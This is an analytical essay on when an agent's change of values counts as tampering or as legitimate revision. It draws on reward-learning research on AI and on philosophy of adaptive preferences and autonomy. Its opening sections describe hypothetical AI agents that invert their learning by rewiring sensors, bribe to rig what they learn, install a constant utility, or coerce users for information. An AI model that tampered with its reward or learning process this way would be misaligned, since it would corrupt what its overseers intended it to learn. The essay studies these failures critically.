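An agent can pass the expected-belief test and still corrupt what it learns. Suppose the agent on the grid starts at 50–50 and rewires its microphone so that it hears "rocks" when the user says "diamonds", and vice versa. It still expects each word with probability 0.5, so its expected belief hasn't changed. But if it trusts the microphone and the user tells the truth, it will be certain of the wrong answer.

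The trick depends on the even odds. If the agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the user wants diamonds, reversing the answers lowers its expected belief in diamonds to 1/3, and the action fails. Everitt and Hutter list a similar reversal among the delusions that pass in their chess example, which has the same 2/3 to 1/3 split. But by their definition, the reversal would fail in the losing position, and uneven probabilities usually excluded it in their simulation.

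*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which Armstrong wrote with Laurent Orseau, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, distinguishes two properties of a learning process. The process is *unriggable* if its updates obey an algebraic restriction roughly like conservation of expected ethics. It is *uninfluenceable*, a stronger requirement, if what the agent learns depends entirely on background facts about its environment. An agent can sometimes completely invert an unriggable process, as in the microphone example. It can't do this to an uninfluenceable process, because rewiring its equipment doesn't change what the user really wants.

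Riggable processes can be worse, because an agent may knowingly lose reward on every hypothesis to steer what it learns. Suppose that bribing reduces the agent's reward by 0.2 points a step. If the user wants rocks, the agent gets 1.8 by bribing and 2 by asking. If the user wants diamonds, the agent that bribes gathers rocks anyway and gets −2.2, instead of the 1 it would get by asking. Bribing earns less in both cases, but an agent that scores itself by the belief that the bribe produces expects 1.8 from bribing and 1.5 from asking, so it chooses the bribe.

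Uninfluenceable learning is hard to achieve. According to *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Even a rule as simple as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent". If either definition is loose, an agent could satisfy the rule by asking a recording.

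The direct learning agent also depends on its designers' assumptions about how evidence relates to what the user wants. It never observes the intended reward, so it can't check these assumptions against experience. If they are wrong, it may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent needs fewer such assumptions, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Everitt and Hutter suggest making these agents oblivious to changes in the learning process, so that the user can switch off learning if it causes trouble.

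Even a perfect uninfluenceable learner may use bad methods to find the answer it seeks. It can't choose the answer, but it still has an incentive to learn it, and it might interrogate the user by force to learn it sooner.

### When there is no answer to find

In all of these models, the agent is trying to discover something that was settled before it began. Everitt and Hutter assume a fixed, intended task, and Armstrong's agent assigns each candidate utility function a probability of being correct. Something other than the agent's decision has to make one answer right, but it doesn't have to be a moral truth. Armstrong uses "moral fact" to mean only a fact that the agent's programmers have told it to treat as relevant to its morality.

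Many ordinary revisions fit this description. When the elevator's designers found that their first reward left passengers trapped inside, they learned that it didn't measure what they cared about. If a trial shows that patients with better blood test results die just as often as other patients, and a doctor then stops judging the treatment by those results, she has changed her criterion in response to evidence. She couldn't have known before the trial which way it would move her, unless she had arranged the result.

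The fit is much worse when someone has to make up her mind. Suppose a retired teacher has time for either a choir or a canal restoration project, and knows from experience that whichever she joins will become what she cares about most. If we describe her as having a probability of 0.5 for each, signing up for the choir fails the expected-belief test because it raises her expected belief in the choir from 0.5 to 1. Tossing a coin would pass because it leaves the average at 0.5. A rule that allows her to toss a coin but not to choose doesn't seem like a good account of self-government.

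Sometimes the teacher should look for a hidden fact, such as which activity would make her happier. She could spend a month on each, which would be like asking the user. If the month in the choir bored her, she would have learned something. But she might enjoy both months equally, learn everything there is to learn about herself, and still be undecided. The probability of 0.5 would then no longer describe her uncertainty about anything.

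We could also find a fixed target by using the counterfactual agent's method and asking what the teacher would have come to want if she had thought the matter over calmly, with nobody pressing her. We could then object if a canal enthusiast signed her up after an evening of wine and flattery. But the method gives no clear answer if calm reflection could have led her to either group, for instance because she would have chosen whichever she happened to read about first. Somebody also has to decide what counts as calm reflection, much as Everitt and Hutter have to choose a safe policy for their agent.

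She could make the question answerable by adopting a rule, such as doing whatever her sister advises. She would then have to seek that advice honestly, without bribing her sister or waiting until her sister was tired. But adopting the rule would itself be a choice of criterion, which the test doesn't assess. In the formal models, the designers make this choice for the agent when they specify which utility functions are possible and what counts as evidence for them.

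The student who changed his grade doesn't have the same freedom, because whether he had understood the course was already settled when he opened the grade book. The teacher's choice doesn't falsify anything, but the test gives the same result for her as for someone who picks the choir only because he expects to be satisfied with his singing sooner than with a canal.

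## The fox, the pill and the Stoic: making desires easier to satisfy

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) describes a much stronger form of the temptation felt by the man who joins the choir because it will satisfy him sooner. Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to particular friends and family, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would at once replace all these desires with desires only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows that taking it would leave him more satisfied over his lifetime.

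The sermons and the television are real, so the pill is not an experience machine. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains that, in the usual philosophical sense, a preference is satisfied when its content comes true, whether or not the person knows it or feels anything. By that standard, Arneson's new desires really are satisfied when he gets the sermons and television he wants, and would not be if the power went out during his favourite programme. The check for contact with the world therefore gives him no reason to refuse the pill.

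### What speaks for the pill

On a desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. Let $w_i$ be the strength of desire $i$, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the desire comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The simplest version of the theory scores a life by

$$W = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

summed over every desire the person ever has. Suppose that Arneson's present desires would earn him 60 points, since marriages have bad years and philosophical projects often fail, and that the desires he would have after the pill would earn 90. The theory then favours the pill by 30 points. He would be making no factual mistake, and he wouldn't regret it afterwards.

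Most people would still refuse. A man who loves Sam wants Sam to be all right and wants to be there, and feeling content about leaving Sam wouldn't help fulfil either wish. John Rawls complained that a theory of this kind turns us into "bare persons", who would give up any attachment or loyalty for the promise of greater satisfaction.

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, discusses a version of the theory, due to Brian Barry, that avoids the complaint. It is modelled on a view in population ethics that favours making existing people happy but is neutral about creating new happy people. Similarly, we could favour satisfying the desires people already have and be neutral about creating new desires that will be satisfied. The 90 points then give Arneson no reason to take the pill. If his existing desires would still earn 10 points after he took it, perhaps because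 Sam does well alone, he should compare those 10 points with the 60 he would get without the pill.

This version gives the right verdict on the pill, but it makes the theory nearly as conservative as the realistic agent at the chessboard. Under it, someone who could spend an idle month learning to love birdsong would gain nothing from the satisfactions that the new love would bring.

Another possible view, that lives with such different desires can't be compared, implies that we should be neither glad nor sad for the sake of a friend who swallowed the pill by accident. That is hard to believe when he has just walked out on his family.

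Dale Dorsey (2019) describes a less extreme case. Faith is an Air Force pilot who wants to be an astronaut, and would become one if she took one last set of tests. A pill would make her want to be a highly regarded pilot instead, which she already is. Taking it to avoid the tests looks like a waste. But if an eye injury had ended her chances of going into space, coming to want the life she has would seem quite sensible, even though the change in her desires would be the same.

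### The fox and the Stoic

In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation* in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes*, which he developed into a book the following year. A drive changes the fox's preference because the grapes are out of reach, and the fox neither chooses nor notices the process. Elster contrasts the fox with the Stoic or Buddhist, who sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately sets about changing what he wants. Elster calls this *character planning*. The person doing it acts on a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have.

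Someone who misses a promotion could respond in either way. He might decide that the top job was never worth having, as the fox would, or he might change his way of life to enjoy the leisure that the lesser job allows. He might also tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which Elster treats as wishful thinking because it distorts his view of the facts without changing his desire for the job.

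Elster suggests several ways of telling adaptive preferences from others. One is to ask whether the person could do otherwise. If a monk wants to stay in his monastery and knows that he may leave at any time, his wish to stay can't have come from a lack of alternatives. A prisoner who has grown fond of his cell can't leave, so his fondness may be adaptive. This is less likely if he also wants many things he can't have, which suggests that he hasn't generally adjusted his wants to fit his circumstances.

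A second test looks for reversals. Let $P_1$ be a person's strict preferences when one set of options is open to him, and $P_2$ his strict preferences when the set is different. Elster tentatively proposes that autonomous preferences should never include two options $x$ and $y$ such that

$$x\,P_1\,y \quad\text{and}\quad y\,P_2\,x.$$

The fox may stop caring about the grapes, but he shouldn't also start to prefer strawberries to raspberries if he used to prefer raspberries. Elster's darker example is a man who, while free, would most like to be a free civilian, then a concentration camp prisoner, and last a guard. Inside the camp, he comes to prefer being a guard to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would call it truly Stoic self-mastery.

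People with adaptive preferences also tend to think less of what they can't have, while in character planning they try to think more of what they can have. A man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the defects of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him. Adaptive preferences also tend to overshoot, so people end up wanting less than they could get. Elster concedes that in general we can tell the two apart only by how the desire was formed.

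None of these tests rules out Arneson's pill. Arneson knows he is free to refuse it. The pill reverses his ranking of philosophy and television, but the reversal test is meant for changes that come with a change of options, and his options stay the same. Without that restriction, everyone who ever changed their mind would fail the test. He also takes the pill deliberately, which groups him with the Stoic rather than the fox.

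Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never clearly distinguishes the fox's change of desire from the Stoic's. Both changes have causes. The fox's change is unconscious, but that isn't enough to distinguish it, because people seldom consciously form a desire for food or sleep. A second-order desire guides the Stoic, but resignation may have produced that desire too.

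Colburn argues that the fox is under *covert influence*, meaning that the explanation of his preference would stop being the explanation if he knew about it. Colburn gives the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame ice cream advertisements during a film. A customer comes out wanting ice cream and thinks he wants it for its virtues. If he learns of the trick, he must either find some other reason to want it or treat the desire as an alien craving. Similarly, the fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them.

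This improves on Elster's account of the fox, but it doesn't help with the pill, whose effects Arneson knows in advance. Colburn presents freedom from covert influence as necessary for independent judgement but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

### Satisfaction and autonomy

Elster cares about the difference because people can become less satisfied as they become more autonomous. A wartime study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Elster suggests, as one possible explanation, that frequent promotion frees people from adaptive preferences, so they begin to want what they had given up on. He applies the same idea to the Industrial Revolution. Suppose that people's total satisfaction fell from 60 to 50 because their wants grew faster than their means. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must prefer the earlier state.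 Elster thinks this can't always be right, and that it can be worth losing some satisfaction to have wants that are one's own.

Other philosophers think Elster is too hard on adaptation. Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would disregard such preferences altogether. Donald Bruckner goes further and argues that many of them are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal of a preference separates the good ones from the bad. Everyone's tastes depend partly on what was available to them. A woman who grew up far from the sea and loves swimming in lakes has no reason to distrust that love. Dorsey argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are objectionable, it isn't because they are adaptive.

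The reasons a person can give for a preference when she appraises it still matter, whether or not her endorsement would settle the matter. The swimmer can point to qualities of the water, while a man who took Arneson's pill could recommend television only on the grounds that he now wants it and can easily get it.

### Reasons for wanting and reasons to have the want

Philosophers discuss this difference as the problem of the "wrong kind of reason". *Reasons Wrong and Right* (Sharadin 2015) gives the example of two reasons to admire someone, that she is generous and that she will pay you to admire her. Derek Parfit calls the first kind of reason *object-given* and the second *state-given*. An object-given reason for a desire lies in the merits of what is desired, and a state-given reason lies in the benefits of having the desire.

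In *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, Gertken and Kiesewetter trace the distinction to attempts to define value in terms of reasons. One such account defines a valuable thing as one that there are reasons to favour. If payment counted as a reason of the relevant kind, anyone rich enough could become admirable by paying people to admire him.

Pamela Hieronymi's *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005) traces the confusion to the idea that a reason is anything that counts in favour of an attitude. Under that definition, a person's generosity and a payment for admiring her are both reasons to admire her. Hieronymi proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The generosity bears on whether the person is admirable, while the payment bears on whether it would be good to admire her. The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) illustrates her distinction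 with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. The money is a good reason to have a hypnotist instil the belief, but it isn't evidence that grass is blue.

The two distinctions may not match exactly. If a decisive test result will arrive tomorrow, that seems a proper reason not to make up your mind today, though it concerns the timing of your belief more than its truth.

Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, argues that the most important practical reasons include reasons for having the desires we act on. The facts that make an aim worth achieving give us reason both to have the aim and to pursue it. He denies that a desire by itself gives us any reason. If its frustration would be distressing or distracting, the distress or distraction gives us the reason.

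This suggests the hypothesis that an agent tampers when it changes a criterion to get the satisfaction the new one will yield, and revises legitimately when it responds to the merits of what it comes to value. On this view, the student who came to care about understanding revised her criterion legitimately, because she noticed something about the material. The program that gave up chess after studying thousands of scores would also be revising legitimately. The student with the grade book tampered, because he noticed only that a self-awarded A is easy to get. The man who takes the pill and the chess program that installs a constant utility of 1 tamper in the same way.

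The fox doesn't fit the hypothesis as it stands, because he doesn't act for a reason. Despising the grapes makes him feel better, and this explains why he despises them, but he never weighs that benefit. The hypothesis has to cover changes caused by relief from frustration, as well as changes an agent makes to get that relief.

The Stoic is harder to classify. Elster describes someone who reshapes his wants so that he can fulfil more of them. That is a state-given reason, so the hypothesis counts Elster's model of good character planning as tampering. Many Stoics and Buddhists would instead say they have learned that fame and riches aren't worth the trouble, which is a claim about the objects of desire.

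*Sour grapes* (2016), the online edition of the corresponding chapter in Elster's book, opens with a remark by S.-C. Kolm. He says that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism, except that the fox reached it through an illusion about the grapes instead of by exposing the illusion of desire. Two people can therefore give up the same ambition with equal calm, one because he recognized the desire as an illusion and the other because he wanted to be calm.

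An agent can also fake an object-given reason. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* argues that some adaptive preferences are irrational because people change the meaning of the reasons behind them. For example, a woman who wants a challenging job and fails to get one might decide that her dull job is challenging because it is a challenge to stay awake. She still appeals to the merits of the work, but she has changed the meaning of "challenging" to fit the job she has.

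### Exercise and impossible ambitions

Many state-given reasons are respectable. A doctor warns a man about his blood pressure. The man hates running but knows he will keep it up only if he learns to like it, so he joins a club, runs by the river and pays attention to whatever he enjoys. He cultivates the taste because having it will be good for him, and nobody would accuse him of rigging his standards.

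Persson's *Primary and Secondary Reasons* defends the view that some of what we call reasons for an attitude are really reasons for wanting or trying to have it. On this view, the doctor's warning is a reason for the man to try to like running, and if he succeeds, he will like it for its rhythm and the cold air. This seems true to how people acquire tastes. But it doesn't rescue the hypothesis, because the pill case can be described the same way. Greater satisfaction is a reason for Arneson to want the new desires, and once he has them he may like television for its plots.

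Giving up an impossible ambition raises a different difficulty, because the same decision can be wise or evasive. A 34-year-old rower who has just missed Olympic selection for the third time might start coaching because she has only so many years and can do some good with them, while still thinking that the Olympics would have been splendid. Or she might start coaching and tell everyone that the Games are corrupt and that real athletes don't bother with them. If the selectors then offered her a place, she would accept at once in the first case, whereas in the second she might change her mind about how corrupt the Games are.

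The first woman has changed her goal and largely kept her criterion. An aim's impossibility is a good reason to stop pursuing it, but doesn't show whether the aim was worth having. Even as a reason to stop, it isn't always decisive, since some people would rather fail at a cause than abandon it.

We could repair the hypothesis by narrowing which state-given reasons it rules out. A state-given reason would be acceptable when the benefit is something the agent already cared about, and suspect when the benefit is satisfaction itself. The runner's reason is acceptable because he cared about his health before he cared about running. So is the reason of a rower who lets an ambition fade because it keeps her awake and makes her short with her children, since she already wanted sleep and a peaceful home. As Parfit's view implies, her reason is the distress, not the satisfaction of having fewer unmet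 desires.

Satisfaction is a strange thing to want for its own sake. If you acquired a strong desire that seven be a prime number, no event could fail to meet that criterion, so the desire could never be frustrated, and $W$ would rise by its strength. But if having the desire felt like nothing and changed nothing else, it's hard to see what you would have gained.

The repair needs a further condition: the benefit must also outweigh the harm the change does to the person's other prior ends. Most people recognize contentment as one end among others, and Arneson presumably enjoys being content, so if recognition were enough, he could take the pill for the contentment. But he would lose Sam, his friends and his work, whereas the runner loses a few hours a week. A change made for a state-given reason therefore has to pass something like the realistic agent's test. A change made because of the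 merits of a new object doesn't, so the condition doesn't rule out the program that discovers music.

The repaired rule still permits one awkward case. The chess program that takes up beautiful play under threat of being switched off has a state-given reason, and going on playing counts as a benefit by its prior ends. Few would call its change self-government, so the rule seems better at detecting tampering than at certifying autonomy.

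### The hedonist's reply

A hedonist thinks that pleasure is the only thing worth having for its own sake. She could accept the repaired rule and take the pill, provided that it delivers pleasure. She would gain something she already valued and give up nothing else that she values in itself. She would say that she is doing what the runner did, cultivating wants that serve an end she already has.

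Her answer is sound as far as it goes. In her case the pill changes only what she pursues to meet her ultimate criterion, much as the elevator's designers changed their reward function. The criterion itself stays the same, since she will judge her life by its pleasantness both before and after taking the pill. Whether her life meets that criterion still depends on how she will feel, which she can't simply decide. Elster holds that happiness requires wanting somewhat more than one can have, and quotes Leibniz, who held that restlessness is essential to it. If they are right, a pill that left her nothing to strive for might make her less happy than a difficult marriage and a mountain bike would.

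She could also do something that counts as tampering by her own standard. Suppose she ends each day by scoring its pleasantness out of ten in a diary, and after a dreary winter decides to write a ten every night. Her scores improve even though her days are no more pleasant. If she then redefines pleasure as whatever she happens to be feeling, she makes the same mistake as the woman who found it challenging to stay awake.

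The hedonist may object that the rule is unfair to her theory, because it treats Arneson's love of Sam as an independent end when, in her view, he loves Sam for the pleasure it brings. Arneson can answer that he would refuse the pill even if he were certain it would bring him more pleasure, which is good evidence that he wants something else as well. She can still say that he is wrong to want it, but that is a disagreement about what has merit. If her arguments persuaded him, he would be responding to object-given reasons and could consistently take the pill. But if he first found hedonism convincing only when someone offered him the pill, he might have changed his philosophy to suit the offer, as the fox changed his taste because the grapes were out of reach.

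## The willing addict and the brainwashed philosopher: endorsement and history

Suppose Arneson takes the pill, and it not only makes him like television but also convinces him that television is what he ought to care about. If a friend asks him the next morning whether his new desires are really his own, he will sincerely say yes. An influential theory of free action seems to imply that he is right.

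### The willing addict

In a 1971 essay reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982), Harry Frankfurt built the theory on second-order desires like the one that guides Elster's Stoic. He was most interested in a person's wish for a particular desire to move him to act. He imagined three drug addicts with the same irresistible craving. One wants not to act on the craving but does so anyway. Another has no view about which of his desires should move him to act. The third is delighted with his addiction and would do whatever he could to restore the craving if it began to fade.

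None of them has free will in Frankfurt's sense, because the craving would move them whatever they thought of it. Yet Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for it. The craving moves him because of his physiology, but also because he wants it to, and by wanting this "he has made this will his own". Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, notes that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over what they do but differ in whether their actions express who they are.

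The theory suggests that a new motivational criterion belongs to an agent if the agent endorses it. The student who came to care about understanding, for example, is presumably glad she does.

It is less clear why a second-order desire should settle the matter. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, unless the person identifies with those too. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves nothing further to ask. Someone who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can dismiss the question of whether he wants to want that. This is convincing if he became decisive by thinking about his work, but a hypnotist might make him just as decisive.

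### Installing approval along with the criterion

Watson also suggests that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to love their lives, might meet Frankfurt's requirements. He admits that the same problem affects his own theory, which appeals to a person's values instead of her second-order desires.

Suppose an agent has a criterion $c$ and a standard $e$ by which it ranks possible criteria. A change replaces them with $c'$ and $e'$. If we ask the agent afterwards, it will endorse the change as long as $e'$ ranks $c'$ above the alternatives. But for any criterion $c'$, someone can write a standard that gives $c'$ a score of 1 and every other criterion a score of 0. Whoever can rewrite both the criterion and the standard can therefore get the agent to endorse any change.

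Adding a third level of desire doesn't help if the same person can rewrite that too. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that moving to higher levels of desire can't guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced the higher-order desires. Requiring all of someone's desires to fit together doesn't help either. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that brainwashers could condition someone so severely that her whole life develops coherently according to their instructions.

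The chess program that installs a constant utility of 1 neither endorses nor rejects its new function, because keeping the function and dropping it score the same. But whoever wrote the function could easily add a standard that ranks it first.

Approval afterwards can still be informative if the change did not alter the standard by which the agent judges its criteria. A man who takes up running for his health and comes to love it can still use his earlier ideas about a good life to judge whether running deserves a place in his own. His approval is less informative if the change has altered those ideas too.

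### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, discuss a 1995 example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove any competing values. Beth now loves her long days in the office. If she reflects critically on her priorities, she reaches the same conclusion Ann would.

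Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. Since their present states of mind match in every relevant way, the difference must lie in how those states came about.

Frankfurt, by contrast, wrote that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire that fits the rest of his psychology, how he came to have it makes no difference to his responsibility (quoted in Mele 2025, *Moral Responsibility*). In 1971 he had already considered a willing addict whom someone else had deliberately addicted. He thought the addict and the other person might both be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flip separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for its going on.

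This is easier to accept about responsibility than about self-government. We could hold the new Beth to the promises she makes to her students and still deny that she governed the change in her values.

Beth would pass some of the checks that other agents failed. Her new criterion depends on the world, since an argument she has worked on for months can turn out to be invalid. She can also recommend philosophy on its merits, in the same words as Ann. But neither those merits nor anything else she considered led her to change. The dean's reasons explain the change, and she never had a chance to weigh them.

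### When the agent arranges the change

Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009) sets out Mele's explanation of what went wrong. Roughly, a person is compelled to have a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and if this has left her practically unable to get rid of it. Those capacities include the ability to assess and revise her values. A father who couldn't stop loving his children if he tried isn't compelled in this sense, if his love grew through years of looking after them. A value planted by a hypnotist may not count either, if its owner can think it over and drop it.

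Mele's condition for authentic values exempts compulsion that the person arranges for herself. If Beth had hired the brainwashers, that condition would not count against her new values. The chess program and the student with the grade book also arranged their own changes, so neither change is illegitimate under a theory that requires an outside manipulator.

Arranging a change doesn't guarantee control over its results. Weimer retells Mele's case of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself a heroin addict in order to experience the effects. She later decides that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should get rid of her desire for the drug, but she can't. Mele proposed that a person has a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge it best to do so. The chess program easily meets this condition, because its constant function never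 gives it any reason to judge that it should change back.

### Learning where a desire came from

Christman's theory, unlike Mele's, depends on the person's own view of her history. Under his 1991 conditions, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

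Beth fails these conditions because she would certainly have resisted the brainwashers. Arneson might pass if he took the pill knowingly and rationally. Christman accepts results of this kind. When a critic says that a particular process must destroy autonomy, he replies that he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. The ban on self-deception may exclude the student with the grade book if he half knows that his A means nothing.

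In a later version of the theory, Christman considers how the person would react if she thought about a desire in light of its history. The desire isn't autonomous if she would then be alienated from it, meaning she would feel and judge that it can't be part of an acceptable story of her life. For example, a woman might discover that she became a lawyer only because her parents had secretly paid her teachers to discourage her from painting. If she can no longer see the law as her own choice, her commitment to it isn't autonomous on this view.

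Weimer objects that a person's present psychology determines how she would react. If Beth learned what the dean did, she may think it the best thing that ever happened to her, because she would otherwise have wasted years on holidays, even though it would have horrified her under her old values. Christman warned of a similar danger in 1991, that fierce conditioning could make someone identify with a desire even after she learned its source.

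His revised theory requires the imagined reflection to be free of distorting influences. Ann's values presumably don't distort her reflection. To say that Beth's identical but implanted values distort hers, we would already need to know that brainwashing makes values inauthentic, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

The test may also be too strict. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that theories based on endorsement or non-alienation have difficulty with cases of "authentic alienation". Someone might dislike his ambition and wish he were more easygoing, yet still be more fully himself when he acts on that ambition than when he tries to relax.

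### Agents with no past

If history matters, it is hard to judge an agent that has none. Mele imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and can shed any of them. He sees no obvious reason why she couldn't have her values autonomously from her first moment. He also imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that scientists grow for years without consciousness, then give a real person's psychological profile and wake for at most a minute. He doesn't know whether a minuteling would be responsible for a decision it made.

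One reply is that an instant agent like Athena is impossible. On Donald Davidson's view of what gives thoughts their content, a being that appeared in this way would have no thoughts, though this wouldn't exclude minutelings, whose profiles come from real people. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require a particular kind of history. A responsible agent must have come to see itself, on appropriate evidence, as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others may fairly praise or resent. But defenders of Frankfurt's approach can ask why an instant agent with the same view of itself should be any less responsible.

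Mele prefers a negative condition, which requires only that an agent lack a certain kind of bad history. In his clearest cases, manipulators reverse a character that someone spent years shaping. For example, a woman who worked hard to become kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. This condition seems more defensible because it accounts for Beth without counting against Athena.

Children make the question harder, because nobody chooses the values they start with. Mele describes Mickey, a nice little boy who is about to perform the first action for which he will be morally responsible. If manipulators gave him a rascal's values overnight and he was unkind the next morning, it would seem unfair to blame him. Michael McKenna argues that the source of a small child's first values doesn't matter, since the child gets them by luck in any case. Mele replies that Mickey had already learned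 a little from the results of his behaviour and adjusted it, so he had some control over his values, even if not enough to make him responsible for them.

### Policies that hold a life together

The philosopher Michael Bratman bases self-government on how people organize their lives over time. People adopt policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons. A man might have a policy of giving no weight to his wish for revenge when deciding how to deal with his brother. On Bratman's view, such a policy can express where the man himself stands because it connects his past decisions with his present conduct and his plans. This offers an answer to Watson's complaint that a second-order desire is just one more desire.

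An abrupt rewrite can break these connections. If Beth had been saving for a year abroad with her sister, the brainwashing might end the plan without her deciding to give it up. An ordinary convert to the scholarly life would have to deal with the plan, perhaps by postponing the trip or apologizing to her sister.

Speed is a poor basis for judging a change, though. The sect member from earlier lost his old values over months, and each day may have been closely connected with the one before. The doctor who stopped relying on blood tests may have changed her mind in an afternoon, because she had a long-standing policy of following the evidence. A self-modifying program could also replace its criterion in a millisecond and keep the policies that led it to do so.

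Beth's new policies will also begin to link what she does from one day to the next. After ten years, they may organize her life as thoroughly as Ann's policies organize hers. It seems reasonable to say that Beth is then governing herself by her values, even though she had no control over how she acquired them. If so, a criterion can become the agent's own even when the change that introduced it was not an autonomous revision.

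### Asking before, afterwards and with both in view

An agent could seek its own approval for a change at three different times. The dean should have asked Beth beforehand, but prior approval isn't always a good sign. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) considers artificial persons that can rewrite their own code. One is like an alcoholic whose desire to drink is stronger than her desire to stop wanting to drink. Such a machine might delete its wish to reform because the wish makes it feel guilty. It approves of the deletion beforehand, understands it and carries it out itself, but it is disabling the part of itself that objected to the stronger desire.

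A good change can also lack prior approval. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable, reflects on what he has done, and ends up a peace activist. The young mercenary might well have refused this future if offered it.

Another weakness of a series of approvals is that it may not cover the side effects of each revision. In what Suber calls "desire surfing", a machine revises its code to pursue desire $A$, and the revision also makes it want $B$. It then revises itself to pursue $B$ and comes to want $C$, until it has become something it would once have found abhorrent. Suber thinks there is little basis for condemning the result if each step is consensual and harms nobody else, and he notes that many sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored. But the machine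 consented only to the revisions and not to the desires that arose as side effects, just as a person who takes a drug for her headaches and develops a passion for gambling has not agreed to become a gambler.

Approval after the change has the problem that Beth illustrates. Suber remarks that it would be a horrible imposition if he could "make you vile and like it". Disapproval afterwards can be just as unreliable. A man who voluntarily gave up cigarettes may feel three days later that it was the worst decision of his life.

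It would be better to ask someone who understands both criteria. Suber imagines a machine, Hal 1.0, that tests a modification on a copy, Hal 1.1, before deciding which version to keep. But each version may want to erase the other. Even if they share all their information, they may have nobody to settle the dispute, because each judges by its own criterion.

Some invented figures for the chess program show what such a comparison can and can't do. By its chess function, as before, playing on earns 0.5 per step and turning to music 0.05. Suppose that by the new music function, a life of chess scores 0.1 and a life of music 0.8. If we count the new function $\lambda$ times as heavily as the old one, the switch is better when

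$$0.05 + 0.8\lambda > 0.5 + 0.1\lambda,$$

which means that $\lambda$ must be more than about 0.64. Neither function tells us what $\lambda$ should be.

If we replace the music function with the one that always returns 1, this rigged criterion gives both futures the same score, so it adds nothing to the case for adopting it. The comparison is then between $0.05 + \lambda$ and $0.5 + \lambda$, and the old way of life scores higher for every value of $\lambda$. Unlike the realistic agent's test, this one can favour music while always rejecting the constant function.

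The test fails if the new function is instead rigged to return 1 only if the program has installed it, and 0 otherwise. The switch then wins whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.45. Arneson's pill has a similar advantage, because a life of television would score far above a life of philosophy by his new desires.

A person who is moved by both criteria may not be in a fit state to compare them either. Halfway through his recruitment, the sect member might have loved his family, admired the leader, and understood what each life offered. But if he had barely slept for a week, we would have little reason to trust his choice between them.

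### Jazz by choice, cult and algorithm

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online essays, Nora Ammann argues that AI designers must keep their systems from causing illegitimate changes in people's values or preventing legitimate ones. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions.

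Her examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel finds it so dull that he falls asleep at a concert, but like Callard's music student, he suspects that it contains something of value he can't yet hear. He spends weeks listening attentively and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members appreciate it.

Ammann argues that the difference is how far each person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm shows them many videos about it. Ammann thinks this case is only partly legitimate. Finley had no initial inkling, and the algorithm may serve its owner's profits and encourage compulsive viewing, but unlike the cult, it doesn't coerce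 anyone.

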